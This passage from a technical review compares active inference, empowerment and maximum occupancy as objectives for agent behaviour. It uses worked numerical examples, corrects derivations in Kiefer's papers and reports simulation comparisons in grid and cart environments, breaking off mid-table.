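The argument shows that the agent's beliefs about its own plans must fit the way it acts, but not which formula correctly extends free energy to the future. Nuijten and van de Laar (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, recover planning with G from ordinary variational free energy, but only after adding "epistemic priors" to the generative model. In their experiments, these priors make the agent seek information, so that drive comes from an addition to the model rather than from the bound on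 surprise alone.

### Risk, ambiguity and the value of information

Expected free energy has two standard forms. In the first, it is the sum of risk and ambiguity:

G = D[Q(o|plan)‖P(o)] + average of H[P(o|s)]

Q(o|plan) is the distribution of outcomes the agent predicts if it follows the plan. In planning, P(o) stands for the agent's prior preferences, meaning the outcomes it expects and so tries to bring about. Risk is the gap between these two distributions. Ambiguity is how unpredictable the observations would be even if the agent knew the hidden state.

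The second form is

G = −(expected utility + information gain)

Expected utility is the average of ln P(o) over the predicted outcomes. Information gain is how much the agent expects the observation to change its belief about the hidden state. The two forms are equal if the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Some modellers define preferences over hidden states instead of observations. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) shows that risk plus ambiguity can then be larger than the second form.

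*Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the balance with a three-armed gambling machine. One outer arm tends to win and the other tends to lose, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The middle arm wins nothing, but it signals which outer arm tends to win. Once the agent has pulled an outer arm, it can't switch to the other.

For example, suppose the good arm wins 80 per cent of the time and the bad arm 20 per cent. The agent's prior preferences assign probabilities of 4/9 to winning, 2/9 to each of the two possible signals and 1/9 to losing. All values in the table are in nats.

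| What the agent knows | Plan | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected utility | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Pull the middle arm | 0.81 | 0 | −1.50 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Nothing yet | Pull the left arm | 0.81 | 0.50 | −1.50 | 0.19 | 1.31 |
| Left is the good arm | Pull the middle arm | 1.50 | 0 | −1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Left is the good arm | Pull the left arm | 0.59 | 0.50 | −1.09 | 0 | 1.09 |

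At first both plans have the same expected utility, so the agent chooses the middle arm because it is more informative. Once the agent has seen the signal, it has nothing left to learn, so it stops exploring without being told to and chooses the left arm, which is likely to bring the preferred outcome.

Learning which arm is good doesn't change the ambiguity of any arm, because ambiguity depends on how noisy the arm is and not on what the agent knows. So in the first form of G, the change of plan comes entirely from risk. The middle arm becomes riskier because the agent now predicts a single signal, but its preferences are spread over several outcomes.

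How a flickering screen affects the agent depends on how the modeller describes it. If the flicker is noise in the agent's observations, the agent learns nothing from it about any hidden state, and the information gain is zero. If the picture on the screen is itself a hidden state that keeps changing, every glance provides information, so the agent has a reason to keep watching.

### Planning over future beliefs

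The simplest active inference agents list whole plans in advance and score every step using their current beliefs. With two moves on the gambling machine, such an agent gives its best score to pulling the middle arm twice, with a total G of 1.62 nats. It counts the same information twice because it doesn't allow for what it will already know after the first pull. The resulting plan is poor, although in practice the agent would plan again after seeing the signal and then choose the good arm.

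Sophisticated inference corrects this by making the agent predict its own future beliefs. Friston and colleagues describe the difference as moving from asking what would happen after an action to asking what the agent would then believe. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) sets out the calculation as a recursion:

G(action) = −(expected utility + information gain) + average G(next action)

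The average covers every observation the first action might produce and every action the agent might take in response, given what it would then believe. If the agent always takes the best second action, pulling the middle arm and then the good arm has a total G of 1.90 nats. Pulling the middle arm twice scores 2.32, and pulling an outer arm twice scores 2.69. Looking first therefore beats guessing by 0.79 nats, compared with 0.50 when the agent considers only its next move.

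Friston and colleagues write that the game would confound an agent that follows Bayesian decision theory, because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff. That is true only if the agent fixes its moves in advance. An agent that planned for how its beliefs would change, but counted only expected utility, would also prefer to look first, by 0.42 nats, because the signal helps it win later. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is closely related to reinforcement learning methods that plan in this way.

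A game that ended after a single move would be the better example of curiosity for its own sake. An agent that counted only expected utility would be indifferent between the middle arm and a guess. The information term would make the active inference agent prefer the middle arm (a G of 0.81 against 1.31), even though it could never act on what it learned.

Planning over beliefs takes a lot of computation. With three arms and two possible observations from each, every move has six branches, which makes about 60 million after ten moves. According to *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023), Friston and colleagues reduce this number by dropping branches whose predicted probability falls below a threshold. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote instead solve a Bellman equation over a grid of possible beliefs. The computation then grows only in proportion to the planning depth, but the number of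 beliefs in the grid multiplies with each additional hidden variable.

### Who writes the preferences?

The agent on the gambling machine tries to win because its prior preferences assign a high probability to winning. In most simulations the modeller writes these preferences by hand, and they work much like a reward function. Any reward r(o) over a finite list of outcomes becomes a preference distribution if the modeller makes P(o) proportional to exp(r(o)). Rewards of ln 4 for winning, ln 2 for a signal and zero for losing give the preferences in the example.

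*Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026), an engineering study, uses preferences "designed to steer behavior" towards a mechanical objective. One of its systems is a beam that should bend as much as possible. The logarithm of the preference rises by one with each level of sensor amplitude, so the system's preferences give each level about 2.7 times the probability of the one below. In practice, this seems hard to distinguish from a reward for bending.

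The numbers also affect how curious the agent is. If the modeller halves the weight of the two signals relative to winning and losing, then in a game of one move G is 1.25 nats for the middle arm and 1.06 for a guess, so the agent no longer looks. Active inference puts information and preferred outcomes on the same scale, but the modeller still decides how much of one the agent will give up for the other.

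Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, write that how to specify preferences has received "hardly any attention". They compared four agents in a grid world, varying how strongly each preferred its goals (hard or soft) and whether it had intermediate goals or only a final one. Agents with intermediate goals performed best overall but learned less about how their actions changed the world. The shape of the preferences therefore affected exploration as well as performance.

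Da Costa and colleagues instead derive preferences and predictions from a single probability distribution. The agent's predictions are the probabilities of events given a particular course of action. Its preferences are the probabilities of the same events when no course of action is specified, so they reflect what usually happens to an agent of this kind, given what it usually does.

For example, suppose a fox takes shelter on nine rainy days out of ten, and stays dry only when it does. Averaged over its actions, it stays dry with probability 0.9, so being dry is its preferred outcome. Sheltering has a risk of −ln 0.9, or 0.11 nats, and staying out has a risk of −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats. Turning these scores into probabilities with exp(−G) gives 0.9 and 0.1, the frequencies the fox started with.

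Da Costa and colleagues prove that this match holds in general for "precise agents", whose observations and actions are fully determined by the course of external events. They argue that people and other large organisms are precise agents because they obey classical mechanics. If so, a modeller can describe any such organism as minimising expected free energy without inventing a reward for it. Kiefer cites this work to argue that a separate preference distribution is common in simulations but isn't a fundamental feature of active inference.

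This reading has an advantage for animals, since nobody writes their reward functions. But it describes a fox's goal without explaining how the fox came to have it. If the fox stayed out on nine rainy days out of ten, being wet would be its preferred outcome, even if that harmed its health. Preferences in this sense therefore don't guarantee homeostasis or viability.

The other reading, that preferences are rewards under another name, fits artificial agents better. To simulate an agent, someone has to supply its model before it has any behaviour to describe. Da Costa and colleagues count it as an advantage that users can write an agent's goals into its world model. They also claim that any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with suitable models. Because active inference can accommodate so many goals, it can't determine which ones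 an agent will have.

### Why the best policy can be deterministic

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that active inference produces much less varied behaviour than MOP. In their version, the agent observes the whole state and has a preference distribution q(s) over states. Expected free energy at the last step is

G(s) = Σ π(a|s) Σ p(s′|s,a) ln [p(s′|s,a) / q(s′)]

The inner sum is a score for each action, and the policy only averages these scores. An average can't be lower than the lowest number in it, so the agent does best by putting all its probability on the action with the lowest score. On the gambling machine, mixing a plan that scores 0.81 with one that scores 1.31 raises the average above 0.81. The agent can choose at random without losing anything only among actions that tie for the lowest score.

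The same reasoning applies to earlier steps. Once the best action at the last step is fixed, each action at the step before also has a definite score, so the best policy there is again to choose the action with the lowest score. Repeating this back to the present shows that the whole policy is deterministic, apart from ties. The argument does not apply to MOP, because its objective includes policy entropy.

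The proof depends on scoring each action separately before averaging. If an agent prefers two places equally and two actions each lead to a different one, each action has a risk of 0.69 nats, so choosing between them at random doesn't lower the risk. If the modeller instead compared the overall distribution of outcomes with the preferences, choosing at random with equal probability would match them exactly and have zero risk.

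Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues go on to show that, under some conditions, active inference is the same as maximising reward. In a deterministic world, each action leads to one state with certainty, so ln p(s′|s,a) is zero and only −ln q(s′) remains. Over an infinite future with discounting, minimising G then means maximising

ln q(s₁) + γ ln q(s₂) + γ² ln q(s₃) + …

which is an ordinary discounted reward with ln q(s) as the reward for reaching state s. If the agent prefers all living states equally and prefers death less, this reward has one value for being alive and a lower value for being dead. Adding a constant and rescaling turns the two values into 1 and 0 without changing the best policy. The agent is then equivalent to the survival-seeking agents that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues use as a comparison for MOP.

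This second result is narrower than the first. It needs equal preferences over living states, because any unevenness gives some of them a higher reward. In a noisy world, the term that vanished reappears as a bonus for unpredictable next states, similar to MOP with β above zero. If some states are hidden, the agent also gains from information. None of these changes gives the agent a reason to randomise its own choices. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote find that, with hidden food, the policy that minimises G is still deterministic apart from ties.

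### Counting the entropy of plans

Kiefer replies that a full variational treatment regards the plan itself as something uncertain that the agent has to infer. Its beliefs about plans should then be as spread out as the evidence allows, just like its beliefs about hidden states. The relevant quantity is generalised free energy, which in its simplest form is

generalised free energy = average of G over plans − H(plans)

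where H(plans) is the entropy of the agent's distribution over plans. Parr and Friston developed generalised free energy by treating future observations as hidden states that time has yet to reveal. Preferences become part of the generative model and pull the agent's beliefs about the future towards good outcomes. In their example, people shop for ingredients because they believe that they will end up eating dinner. The resulting beliefs about plans have the same mathematical form as in the earlier version, although the quantities that go into them differ.

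With entropy included, a mixture of plans can be better than the best single plan. Before the signal, an agent that always pulls the middle arm has an average G of 0.81 nats and no entropy, so its generalised free energy is 0.81. The best mixture pulls the middle arm 45 per cent of the time and each outer arm 27 per cent. Its average G is higher, at 1.09, but subtracting its entropy of 1.07 leaves a generalised free energy of only 0.02.

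The reply therefore shows that active inference need not lead to a deterministic policy. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' proof is correct for the formula they use, but that formula leaves out a term in generalised free energy.

Active inference agents may not vary their behaviour as much as MOP agents do, because an agent can be uncertain about its plans and still always carry out the most probable action. Torresan and colleagues' agents do this. Da Costa and colleagues list it as one of two options; the other is to use the probabilities to model behavioural data. On the gambling machine, an agent that followed this rule would pull the middle arm every time, despite giving it a probability of only 45 per cent.

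The recursion in sophisticated inference also leaves out the entropy of later choices. It averages G over the agent's possible next actions and adds nothing for having many of them. Suppose that one room offers two actions and another offers five, and that all seven have the same G at every step. A MOP agent prefers the room with five, but the recursion gives both rooms the same value. A sophisticated inference agent therefore has no reason to seek out the room with more actions, although it may still choose at random among the actions in whichever room it is in.

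In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) prove that planning with G requires two kinds of correction to ordinary inference. One makes the agent seek information, and the other turns inference about what will happen into a search for the best policy. In three grid worlds, agents with both corrections outperformed agents that lacked either.

The amount of randomness also depends on an inverse temperature, d, which the modeller sets. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote make the probability of an action proportional to exp(−dG). For a single decision, this is the same as minimising the average of G minus 1/d times the policy's entropy. At d = 1, the agent pulls the middle arm first 45 per cent of the time, as in the generalised free energy calculation. At d = 10 it does so 99 per cent of the time, and at d = 0.1 only 34 per cent, barely more than chance.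 As d grows without limit, the policy approaches the deterministic one.

The modeller keeps this freedom even when d is fixed at 1, as in the formula for generalised free energy, because the scale of G also depends on the preferences. If the modeller doubles the differences between the log preferences, with d unchanged, the agent that has seen the signal favours the good arm over the middle arm by 2.3 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1. An active inference agent weighs varied choices against information and preferred outcomes, so the modeller has to decide how much weight to give variety. MOP has no such setting when β is zero, because α then has no effect on the policy.

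## Are empowerment, occupancy and active inference versions of one principle?

Once the entropy of plans is included, active inference looks much more like MOP, because both then favour varied choices. Kiefer goes further and argues that empowerment, MOP and active inference are all forms of constrained entropy maximisation, in which an agent keeps something as varied as it can within some limit. On this view, the theories differ in what the limit is and whether the formula states it explicitly.

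### Entropy under constraints

The idea of constrained entropy comes from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who proposed in 1957 that someone who knows only a few average values should adopt the most spread-out probability distribution that fits them. The choice of plans in active inference fits this rule exactly. On the gambling machine described earlier, the best mixture of plans has an average expected free energy (G) of 1.09 nats, and no other mixture with an average of 1.09 or less has higher entropy. Lowering the maximum allowed average would make the agent's choices less random, as a higher inverse temperature does.

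| Theory | What the agent keeps varied | What limits the variety | Where the limit appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | The outcomes it could bring about | Outcomes must follow reliably from actions | In the formula |
| Active inference | Its beliefs about hidden states and plans | Beliefs must fit its model, including its preferences | In the formula |
| MOP | Its actions, and also events if β is above zero | The agent must remain able to act | In the modelled world |

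MOP is the hardest case for Kiefer because its formula contains only entropy. He argues that the constraint is implicit in how the modeller divides the world into an agent with actions and an environment with states.

All three theories can be described as constrained entropy maximisation, but the entropy is of different things in each. An animal in the dark, for example, can be very uncertain about where it is and still always make the same move. The description also fits agents that the three theories were meant to replace. A conventional agent with a reward and an entropy bonus keeps its actions as varied as it can while still earning a certain average reward. So we can infer little from the description about how an agent will behave until the modeller specifies the constraint.

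### Separating the motive from the machinery

Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, look for common ground in how an agent's choices are computed. They divide active inference into separate parts. The agent first updates its predictions about what each possible sequence of actions would lead to. A scoring function then uses these predictions to score each sequence, and a softmax turns the scores into choices. Only the scoring function represents the agent's motive, so a modeller can replace it without changing the rest.

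Biehl and colleagues write out four functions for scoring a sequence of actions: expected free energy, empowerment, predictive information and knowledge seeking. Empowerment scores a sequence by how much control the agent would have where the sequence leads. Predictive information measures how much the next few sensor readings would reveal about the few after them. Knowledge seeking scores a sequence by how much it would teach the agent about the rules of its world. They treat prior preferences as an extrinsic addition, which a modeller could attach to any of the four.

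Some papers on active inference suggest that expected free energy follows from the same principle as perception, which would make it the only motive consistent with that principle. Biehl and colleagues looked for a generative model in which ordinary variational inference would produce Friston and colleagues' 2015 version of active inference, but couldn't find one. In the closest model they constructed, updating beliefs and choosing actions were two independent minimisations. The 2015 version combines them into one by making the agent's prior over actions depend on the beliefs it is still adjusting. Strictly speaking, the agent then no longer minimises a variational free energy. The same step works with any scoring function, so the single minimisation gives no reason to prefer expected free energy to empowerment.

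MOP fits this division less neatly. A scoring function rates one fixed sequence of actions, and a fixed sequence has no action entropy. The softmax adds some variety but, as in sophisticated inference, it gives the agent no reason to seek states where more actions are available. To reproduce MOP, the score would have to include the randomness of the agent's later choices, which Biehl and colleagues assign to a different part of their framework.

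### Several objectives from one divergence

*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) derives several objectives from a single quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions, which the agent tries to minimize. The first distribution describes what actually happens, including the agent's inputs and its actions, skills or beliefs. The second is a target that serves as both the agent's model of the world and its preferences. The paper's co-authors include Parr and Friston, who helped develop active inference.

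The resulting drive depends on which variables the modeller includes alongside the inputs, and on whether the target links those variables to the inputs:

| Variable included | Linked to inputs in the target? | Resulting drive |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | No | Varied actions |
| Actions | Yes | Empowerment |
| Skills | Yes | Skills with distinguishable results |
| Hidden states or the rules of the world | Yes | Information gain |

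With unlinked actions and no reward, minimising the divergence from a target can give the same result as MOP with β at zero. Suppose the target gives five actions equal probability at every step and leaves the world's own transition probabilities unchanged. The divergence is then ln 5 minus the policy entropy, summed over the steps, so minimising it is the same as maximising MOP's action term, apart from discounting. If the target covered only the available actions, the agent would lose its preference for places with many actions, as it does with the default policy discussed earlier.

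The link to empowerment is weaker. Hafner and colleagues obtain effective empowerment, the information that an agent's actual choices carry about its inputs, rather than the maximum they could carry. The divergence also contains another term. If the agent prefers all inputs equally and its target predicts actions from inputs as well as possible, then for a single step the divergence is

constant − I(A; S′) − H(S′|A) = constant − H(S′)

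Adding H(S′|A) to the mutual information exactly cancels its penalty for noise. For an agent that steps left or right with equal probability, the total is 1 bit both on a firm floor, where all of it is information, and on a floor where the agent slips half the time, where all of it is noise. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer the floor where it has control. Hafner and colleagues see the extra term as a reason to combine empowerment with a search for varied inputs, but an agent that pursued only empowerment would have to drop it.

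Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can describe any system that has settled into a stable pattern, because a modeller can use that pattern as the target. For example, an agent that never moves has zero divergence from a target in which it never moves. The derivation shows which modelling choices produce which drive, but it can't show that animals or artificial agents share a particular target. The paper reports no experiments.

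### Is empowerment active inference without risk?

The appendix to *Sophisticated Inference* makes a more specific claim, which Kiefer quotes as "empowerment is a special case of active inference, when we can ignore risk". The appendix explains that we can ignore risk when all plans are equally risky. The test below was worked out for this report and is not a published result.

Expected free energy alone doesn't show that active inference and empowerment are one principle. If an agent prefers all outcomes equally, minimizing expected free energy means choosing the plan with the highest information gain. Information gain is how much the agent expects to learn about hidden states, which is different from how much control it has. Suppose an agent can only open a shutter to see whether it is raining, and rain is as likely as not. Opening the shutter gives it 1 bit of information, but its empowerment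 is zero because it has no choice to make. If an agent already knows what a light switch does, and the switch always works, the switch gives it 1 bit of empowerment but no information. In a fully observed world without noise, information gain is zero for every plan, although empowerment may be high.

In a simulation by Friston and colleagues, a rat with no preferred location explores an eight-by-eight maze without knowing which squares give a mild shock. It visits nearly every square within 64 moves because it gains information from each new one. When the rat minimises risk alone, it takes one step, returns to its starting square and stays there. A rat that sought empowerment over a short horizon would instead move away from the outer walls and then stop.

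The claim therefore needs generalised free energy, which also includes the entropy of plans. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, likewise proposes an objective for action that differs from expected free energy by an entropy term. If every plan has the same risk r, then

generalised free energy = r + average ambiguity − H(plans)

The agent can't change r, so it maximises H(plans) minus ambiguity. The mutual information between plans and outcomes is H(plans) − H(plans|outcome). The two quantities are equal only if ambiguity equals H(plans|outcome), the uncertainty about the plan that remains once the outcome is known. In a fully observed world ambiguity is zero, so the two quantities are equal only if each outcome reveals which plan the agent followed.

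On the two-step grid, several action sequences can lead to the same cell, so the outcome often doesn't reveal the plan. If the agent prefers the 13 reachable cells equally, all 25 sequences have the same risk, 3.70 bits, so the condition in the claim holds. There is no ambiguity, so the agent maximises the entropy of its plans by choosing all 25 sequences equally often. That entropy is 4.64 bits, but the starting cell's empowerment is only 3.70 bits because of the overlap in outcomes. The agent falls short of even that, since its choice of sequence gives only 3.54 bits of information about where it ends up.

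The gap is wider in the cell with five unconnected buttons, where an agent can have 2.32 bits of plan entropy but has zero empowerment. In both examples, active inference with equal risk reduces to the action entropy that MOP maximises when β is zero. It reduces to empowerment only if every plan also has its own outcome.

Risk must also be equal across all the situations that the agent compares, which is a much stronger condition. Averaged over plans, risk is exactly

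average risk = I(plan; outcome) + D[overall outcomes ‖ preferences]

Because active inference minimises risk, it can penalise the information that plans carry about outcomes. Suppose an agent prefers the left and right sides of a floor equally and can see where it lands. On a firm floor, each step has a risk of 1 bit, because the agent is certain to land on one side although it prefers both equally. If it slips one time in ten, the risk is 0.53 bits, and if it slips half the time, the risk is zero. The two actions are equally risky on any given floor, but an agent that could choose its floor would choose the one where it slips half the time and has no control, whereas an agent that sought empowerment would choose the firm floor.

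### A slip in Kiefer's derivation

Kiefer gives a separate argument for the link, starting from the mutual information between plans and the final observation. In the preprint, Kiefer writes this as H(plan) − H(outcome|plan), which mixes the two correct forms, H(plan) − H(plan|outcome) and H(outcome) − H(outcome|plan). The version published in the journal *Entropy* keeps the same two terms.

The mixed expression is correct only when plans and outcomes have the same entropy, as they do on the slippery floor, where the agent chooses evenly between two actions and ends up equally often on each side. On the two-step grid, for an agent that chooses evenly among all 25 sequences, the expression gives 4.64 bits instead of the correct 3.54.

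Kiefer then replaces H(outcome|plan) with the sum of ambiguity and the entropy of the hidden state. This is correct only if the observation reveals the state. In the example of the animal that smells food in 80 per cent of full corners and 20 per cent of empty ones, if the corner is equally likely to be full or empty, the smell has an entropy of 1 bit. But ambiguity and the entropy of the hidden state add up to 1.72 bits. The extra 0.72 bits is the animal's remaining uncertainty about the corner after smelling it, which Kiefer should have subtracted.

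Part of the conclusion survives. When plans affect observations only through hidden states, a correct decomposition is

I(plan; outcome) = I(plan; state) − I(plan; state|outcome)

Empowerment is therefore highest when an agent can control hidden states and its observations reveal the effects of that control. This supports Kiefer's idea that an agent seeking empowerment has a reason to avoid uninformative observations. It doesn't show that such an agent is an active inference agent, because the equation doesn't reward learning about states the agent can't influence, such as the weather behind the shutter.

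### An exact link between active inference and MOP

Kiefer is on firmer ground in comparing active inference with MOP. He writes that if active inference includes the entropy of plans, the main difference seems to be whether the objective contains an explicit model-evidence constraint. In a single decision, this constraint takes the form of the agent's preferences. If the agent also observes the whole state, generalised free energy is

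−[H(A) + H(S′|A) + average of ln P(S′)]

The first two terms are what MOP maximises when α and β are both 1, and the third contains the agent's preferences. If the agent prefers all states equally, the third term is constant and the two objectives are identical. The agent chooses the slipperiest floor because its equal preferences make it value unpredictable outcomes, as a MOP agent does when β is above zero.

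The match is harder to maintain over several steps. The active inference agent would have to include the entropy of its later choices, which sophisticated inference leaves out of its recursion, and both agents would have to discount the future in the same way. Most MOP experiments also set β to zero, so their agents get no reward for unpredictable events, whereas agents in this version of active inference do.

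### MOP with a penalty for noise

A modeller can bring MOP closer to empowerment by making β negative. With α at 1 and β at −1, a single step is worth

H(A) − H(S′|A)

The agent then gains from varying its actions but loses when their results are unpredictable. Kiefer gives the same expression for mutual information, but with a plan in place of the single action. Mutual information is actually H(S′) − H(S′|A), so the expression has the correct penalty for noise but measures the variety of actions instead of the variety of outcomes.

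On the slippery floor, the negative-β score is 0.53 bits, exactly the same as empowerment. The two differ for the agent below the ledge, which can stay put reliably or jump with an even chance of success. With negative β, it jumps 33 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent in the mixture that achieves empowerment. Its choices then carry 0.317 bits of information about the outcome, close to the maximum of 0.322, which is its empowerment. But the score is 0.58 bits, so in this case negative β is a better guide to how to act than to how much control the agent has.

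The approximation fails when actions have no distinct effects. The five unconnected buttons still score 2.32 bits, because the penalty for noise doesn't lower the score when all actions reliably lead to the same result. The score can also fall below zero, which empowerment never does. For example, an agent whose only action has two equally likely results scores −1 bit. Kiefer regards a negative β as useful in practice but contrary to the spirit of MOP, since the agent no longer tries to occupy as much of its future as possible.

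### Why empowerment doesn't add up over time

Even if MOP with negative β matched empowerment for one step, the two would differ over longer periods. MOP adds up the value of each step, whereas the original form of empowerment measures control only at the end of the action sequence. On the open grid, one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Adding two such steps gives 4.64 bits, but two-step empowerment is 3.70 bits because some routes end in the same cell.

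Adding up one-step empowerments can also underestimate empowerment over several steps. Suppose an agent chooses between two buttons twice, and a screen stays blank after the first press and shows both choices after the second. The agent's one-step empowerment is zero at the start and 1 bit after the first press, for a total of 1 bit. But its two-step empowerment from the start is 2 bits, because it can produce four different displays.

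Mutual information over two moves can be divided into a part for each:

I(A₁,A₂; S₂) = I(A₁; S₂) + I(A₂; S₂|A₁)

When the agent on the grid chooses each move with equal probability, the first part is 1.22 bits and the second is 2.32, for a total of 3.54. But the first part depends on what the agent does next. If the agent always stayed put on its second move, its final cell would identify the first move, and the first part would rise to 2.32 bits. The first move therefore has no fixed score that the agent could record when making it. Hafner and colleagues write their own version of empowerment as a sum over steps, but the sum is only a lower bound, and calculating each step's term requires later inputs.

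The problem largely disappears if the agent's whole route counts as the outcome. On the grid, the route reveals every move, so each of the two steps contributes 2.32 bits, for a total of 4.64 bits. MOP assigns the same path entropy to this behaviour.

### Identities, approximations and analogies

The links between the theories differ in strength, and the exact ones hold only under particular conditions.

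| Link | Kind | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised free energy and MOP with α = β = 1 | Identity | One decision, full observation and equal preferences |
| Hafner and colleagues' divergence with unlinked actions, and MOP with β = 0 | Identity | The target gives the same actions equal probability at every step, with no reward or discounting |
| Generalised free energy and empowerment | Identity | Full observation, no noise, equal risk and a different outcome for every plan |
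| MOP with negative β and empowerment | Approximation | Best over one step, when different actions have different effects |
| Information gain and empowerment | Analogy | Both are mutual information, but one concerns hidden states and the other actions |
| All three as constrained entropy maximisation | Analogy | The entropies and constraints differ |

Kiefer also suggests, by a broader analogy with physics, that all agents maximise occupancy in the very long run, as the boundaries between them dissolve, because the entropy of a closed universe can only increase. He sets aside the distinction between thermodynamic and information entropy, but it matters for the argument about behaviour. A sleeping animal gives off heat, which adds to the entropy of its surroundings, while the entropy of its actions is close to zero. The law that thermodynamic entropy increases therefore can't show that animals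 try to increase the entropy of their actions.

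## How do the three kinds of agent behave in the same environment?

Objectives that coincide under special conditions can still produce different behaviour in a world with walls, hunger and death. Three papers compare the three kinds of agent, and Rubén Moreno-Bote, who helped to propose MOP, co-wrote all of them. Moreno-Bote and Ramírez-Ruiz (2023), in *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared*, used a grid world and a pole on a cart, and concluded that only MOP consistently produces varied behaviour. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues used the same kinds of environment in 2024 and gave the settings in full. In September 2026, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared the agents in a world where the agent often can't tell where food is.

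### Four rooms and a pole

In the first two papers, the agents observe the whole state. The 2024 grid is the four-room world with food in one corner of each room. The empowerment agent considers every sequence of five moves (up to 59,049) and steps to the neighbouring state with the most empowerment. It goes to the middle of a room, from which it can reach many squares, and visits the food when its energy runs low. It then returns to the middle and repeats this cycle for as long as the simulation runs.

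Food affects this agent because hunger limits its movement. With two units of energy left, it can make only two more moves, so many of its five-step sequences end in the same state and its empowerment falls. Hunger has this effect only when the agent has fewer than five units left. That still leaves enough time to reach the food here, because the corner of a room is two diagonal moves from the middle. In a much larger room, the same agent might respond too late.

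The active inference agent looks 200 steps ahead. Its preferences are almost equal across all states, with a slight extra preference for food. It goes to the food and stays there. In their poster on this work, *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle (MOP) Compared*, Moreno-Bote, Ferro and Ramírez-Ruiz attribute this behaviour to the "tiny preference". The MOP agent has no preference for food and moves through all four rooms.

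A slight preference has such a large effect because the agent always takes the best plan, even if its advantage is tiny. Suppose the log preference for the food square is 0.001 nats higher than for any other. Sitting there for 200 steps then improves the total score by 0.2 nats, so the agent stays there. If the agent instead chose among whole plans with probability proportional to exp(−G), where G is expected free energy, sitting still would be only 1.22 times as likely as any single plan that avoided food. There are far more ways to wander than to sit still, so the agent would nearly always wander. The contrast with MOP in this experiment therefore depends on leaving the entropy of plans out of active inference.

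In the cart environment, the empowerment agent considers sequences of three pushes, each held for ten time steps, so it looks 0.6 seconds ahead. It keeps the pole close to upright and makes constant small corrections. Its remaining variability comes from random error in the estimate of empowerment, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues report that a more precise estimate makes the agent even more predictable.

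The active inference agent on the cart prefers all surviving states equally, so it has no preference for an upright pole, but it still keeps the pole away from large angles. At every planning horizon Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested, it visited a less varied set of states than the MOP agent. With a longer horizon it behaved more like the agent that gets a reward for staying alive, as their mathematical argument predicts. The cart is a fairer test than the grid because the modellers gave the active inference agent a preferred location only in the grid.

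### Food that may not be there

Kiefer objected in 2025 that these experiments don't exercise the part of active inference that resolves uncertainty, because the environment has no uncertainty to resolve.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's five-by-five grid does have hidden states, because the agent learns whether a corner holds food only by standing on it. All three agents update their beliefs in the same way. MOP and active inference also share a discount factor of 0.99, which makes them look roughly 100 steps ahead. The active inference agent prefers all living states equally, so it no longer has the slight preference for food.

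The MOP agent stops wandering and heads for food at about 15 units of energy, half its store. No square is more than four moves from a source, but the source may be empty when the agent arrives, so the agent needs enough energy to wait. Suppose an agent sets out from four moves away, finds food on arrival with probability 0.5, and otherwise stays there until the source refills. Its chance of starving is 40 per cent if it starts with 5 units and about 4 per cent if it starts with 15.

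In the main comparison, the active inference agent nearly always chooses the action with the lowest G. It settles at one source and stays close by. The empowerment agent, again with a five-step horizon, also settles near a source and explores only a little around it.

Empowerment over position alone would have drawn the agent towards the centre of the grid instead of towards food. In five moves, an agent in the centre can reach all 25 squares (4.64 bits), while an agent in a corner can reach only 19 (4.25 bits). The pull towards food must therefore come from the other things the agent observes, its energy and the food signal. Near a food source, the agent can end up on the same square either having eaten or not, and these count as different outcomes.

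The paper also reports a second version, in which visiting a source is supposed to affect how quickly it empties. But the printed formulas and parameter values give a full source a 0.2 chance of emptying at each step whether or not the agent is there, as in the first version. Unless a formula or value is misprinted, the second version isn't a separate test.

### Survival against exploration

How widely the active inference agent roams depends on its inverse temperature d, which sets how strictly it favours actions with low G. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote varied d from 0.5 to 10:

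| Inverse temperature d | Use of the two sources | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Travels between them several times per thousand steps | Lives 539 steps on average |
| 1.6 | Reaches the second source in half of its lives | Travels between them at a twentieth of the rate at 0.5 |
| 2.5 | Reaches the second source in 5 per cent of its lives | Choice of action is still fairly random when well fed |
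| 10 | Stays on one source 99.8 per cent of the time | Lives 4,883 steps on average |

Over this range, the entropy of the squares visited falls from 2.7 nats, equivalent to dividing time evenly among 15 squares, to 0.7 nats, equivalent to dividing it evenly between two. The lower figure probably overstates how much a single agent moves. An agent that spends 99.8 per cent of its life on one square has an entropy close to zero, but pooling the records of such agents gives about 0.69 nats (ln 2) if half settle in one corner and half in the other.

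An agent can easily live a long time in this world by standing on a food source and waiting. By calculation from the paper's rules, an agent that never left its corner would live for about 6,000 steps on average if the simulation did not end first. It would die only after a run of about 30 steps without food. Exploring adds risk and brings no material benefit, because the second source is no richer than the first and an agent can live on either.

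MOP's lifespan is closest to that of the active inference agent at d = 0.8, near the adventurous end of the range, so the most cautious active inference agents far outlive it. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote claim that MOP explores more than an active inference agent with a similar lifespan. At d = 0.8, the two agents' choices of action are also about equally random, yet MOP travels between the sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active inference agent only 3.8 times.

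They also spend their time in different places. A useful benchmark is a random walker that never needs to eat, which would spend equal time on every square:

| Distance from the nearest source | MOP | Active inference, d = 0.8 | Random walker that can't starve |
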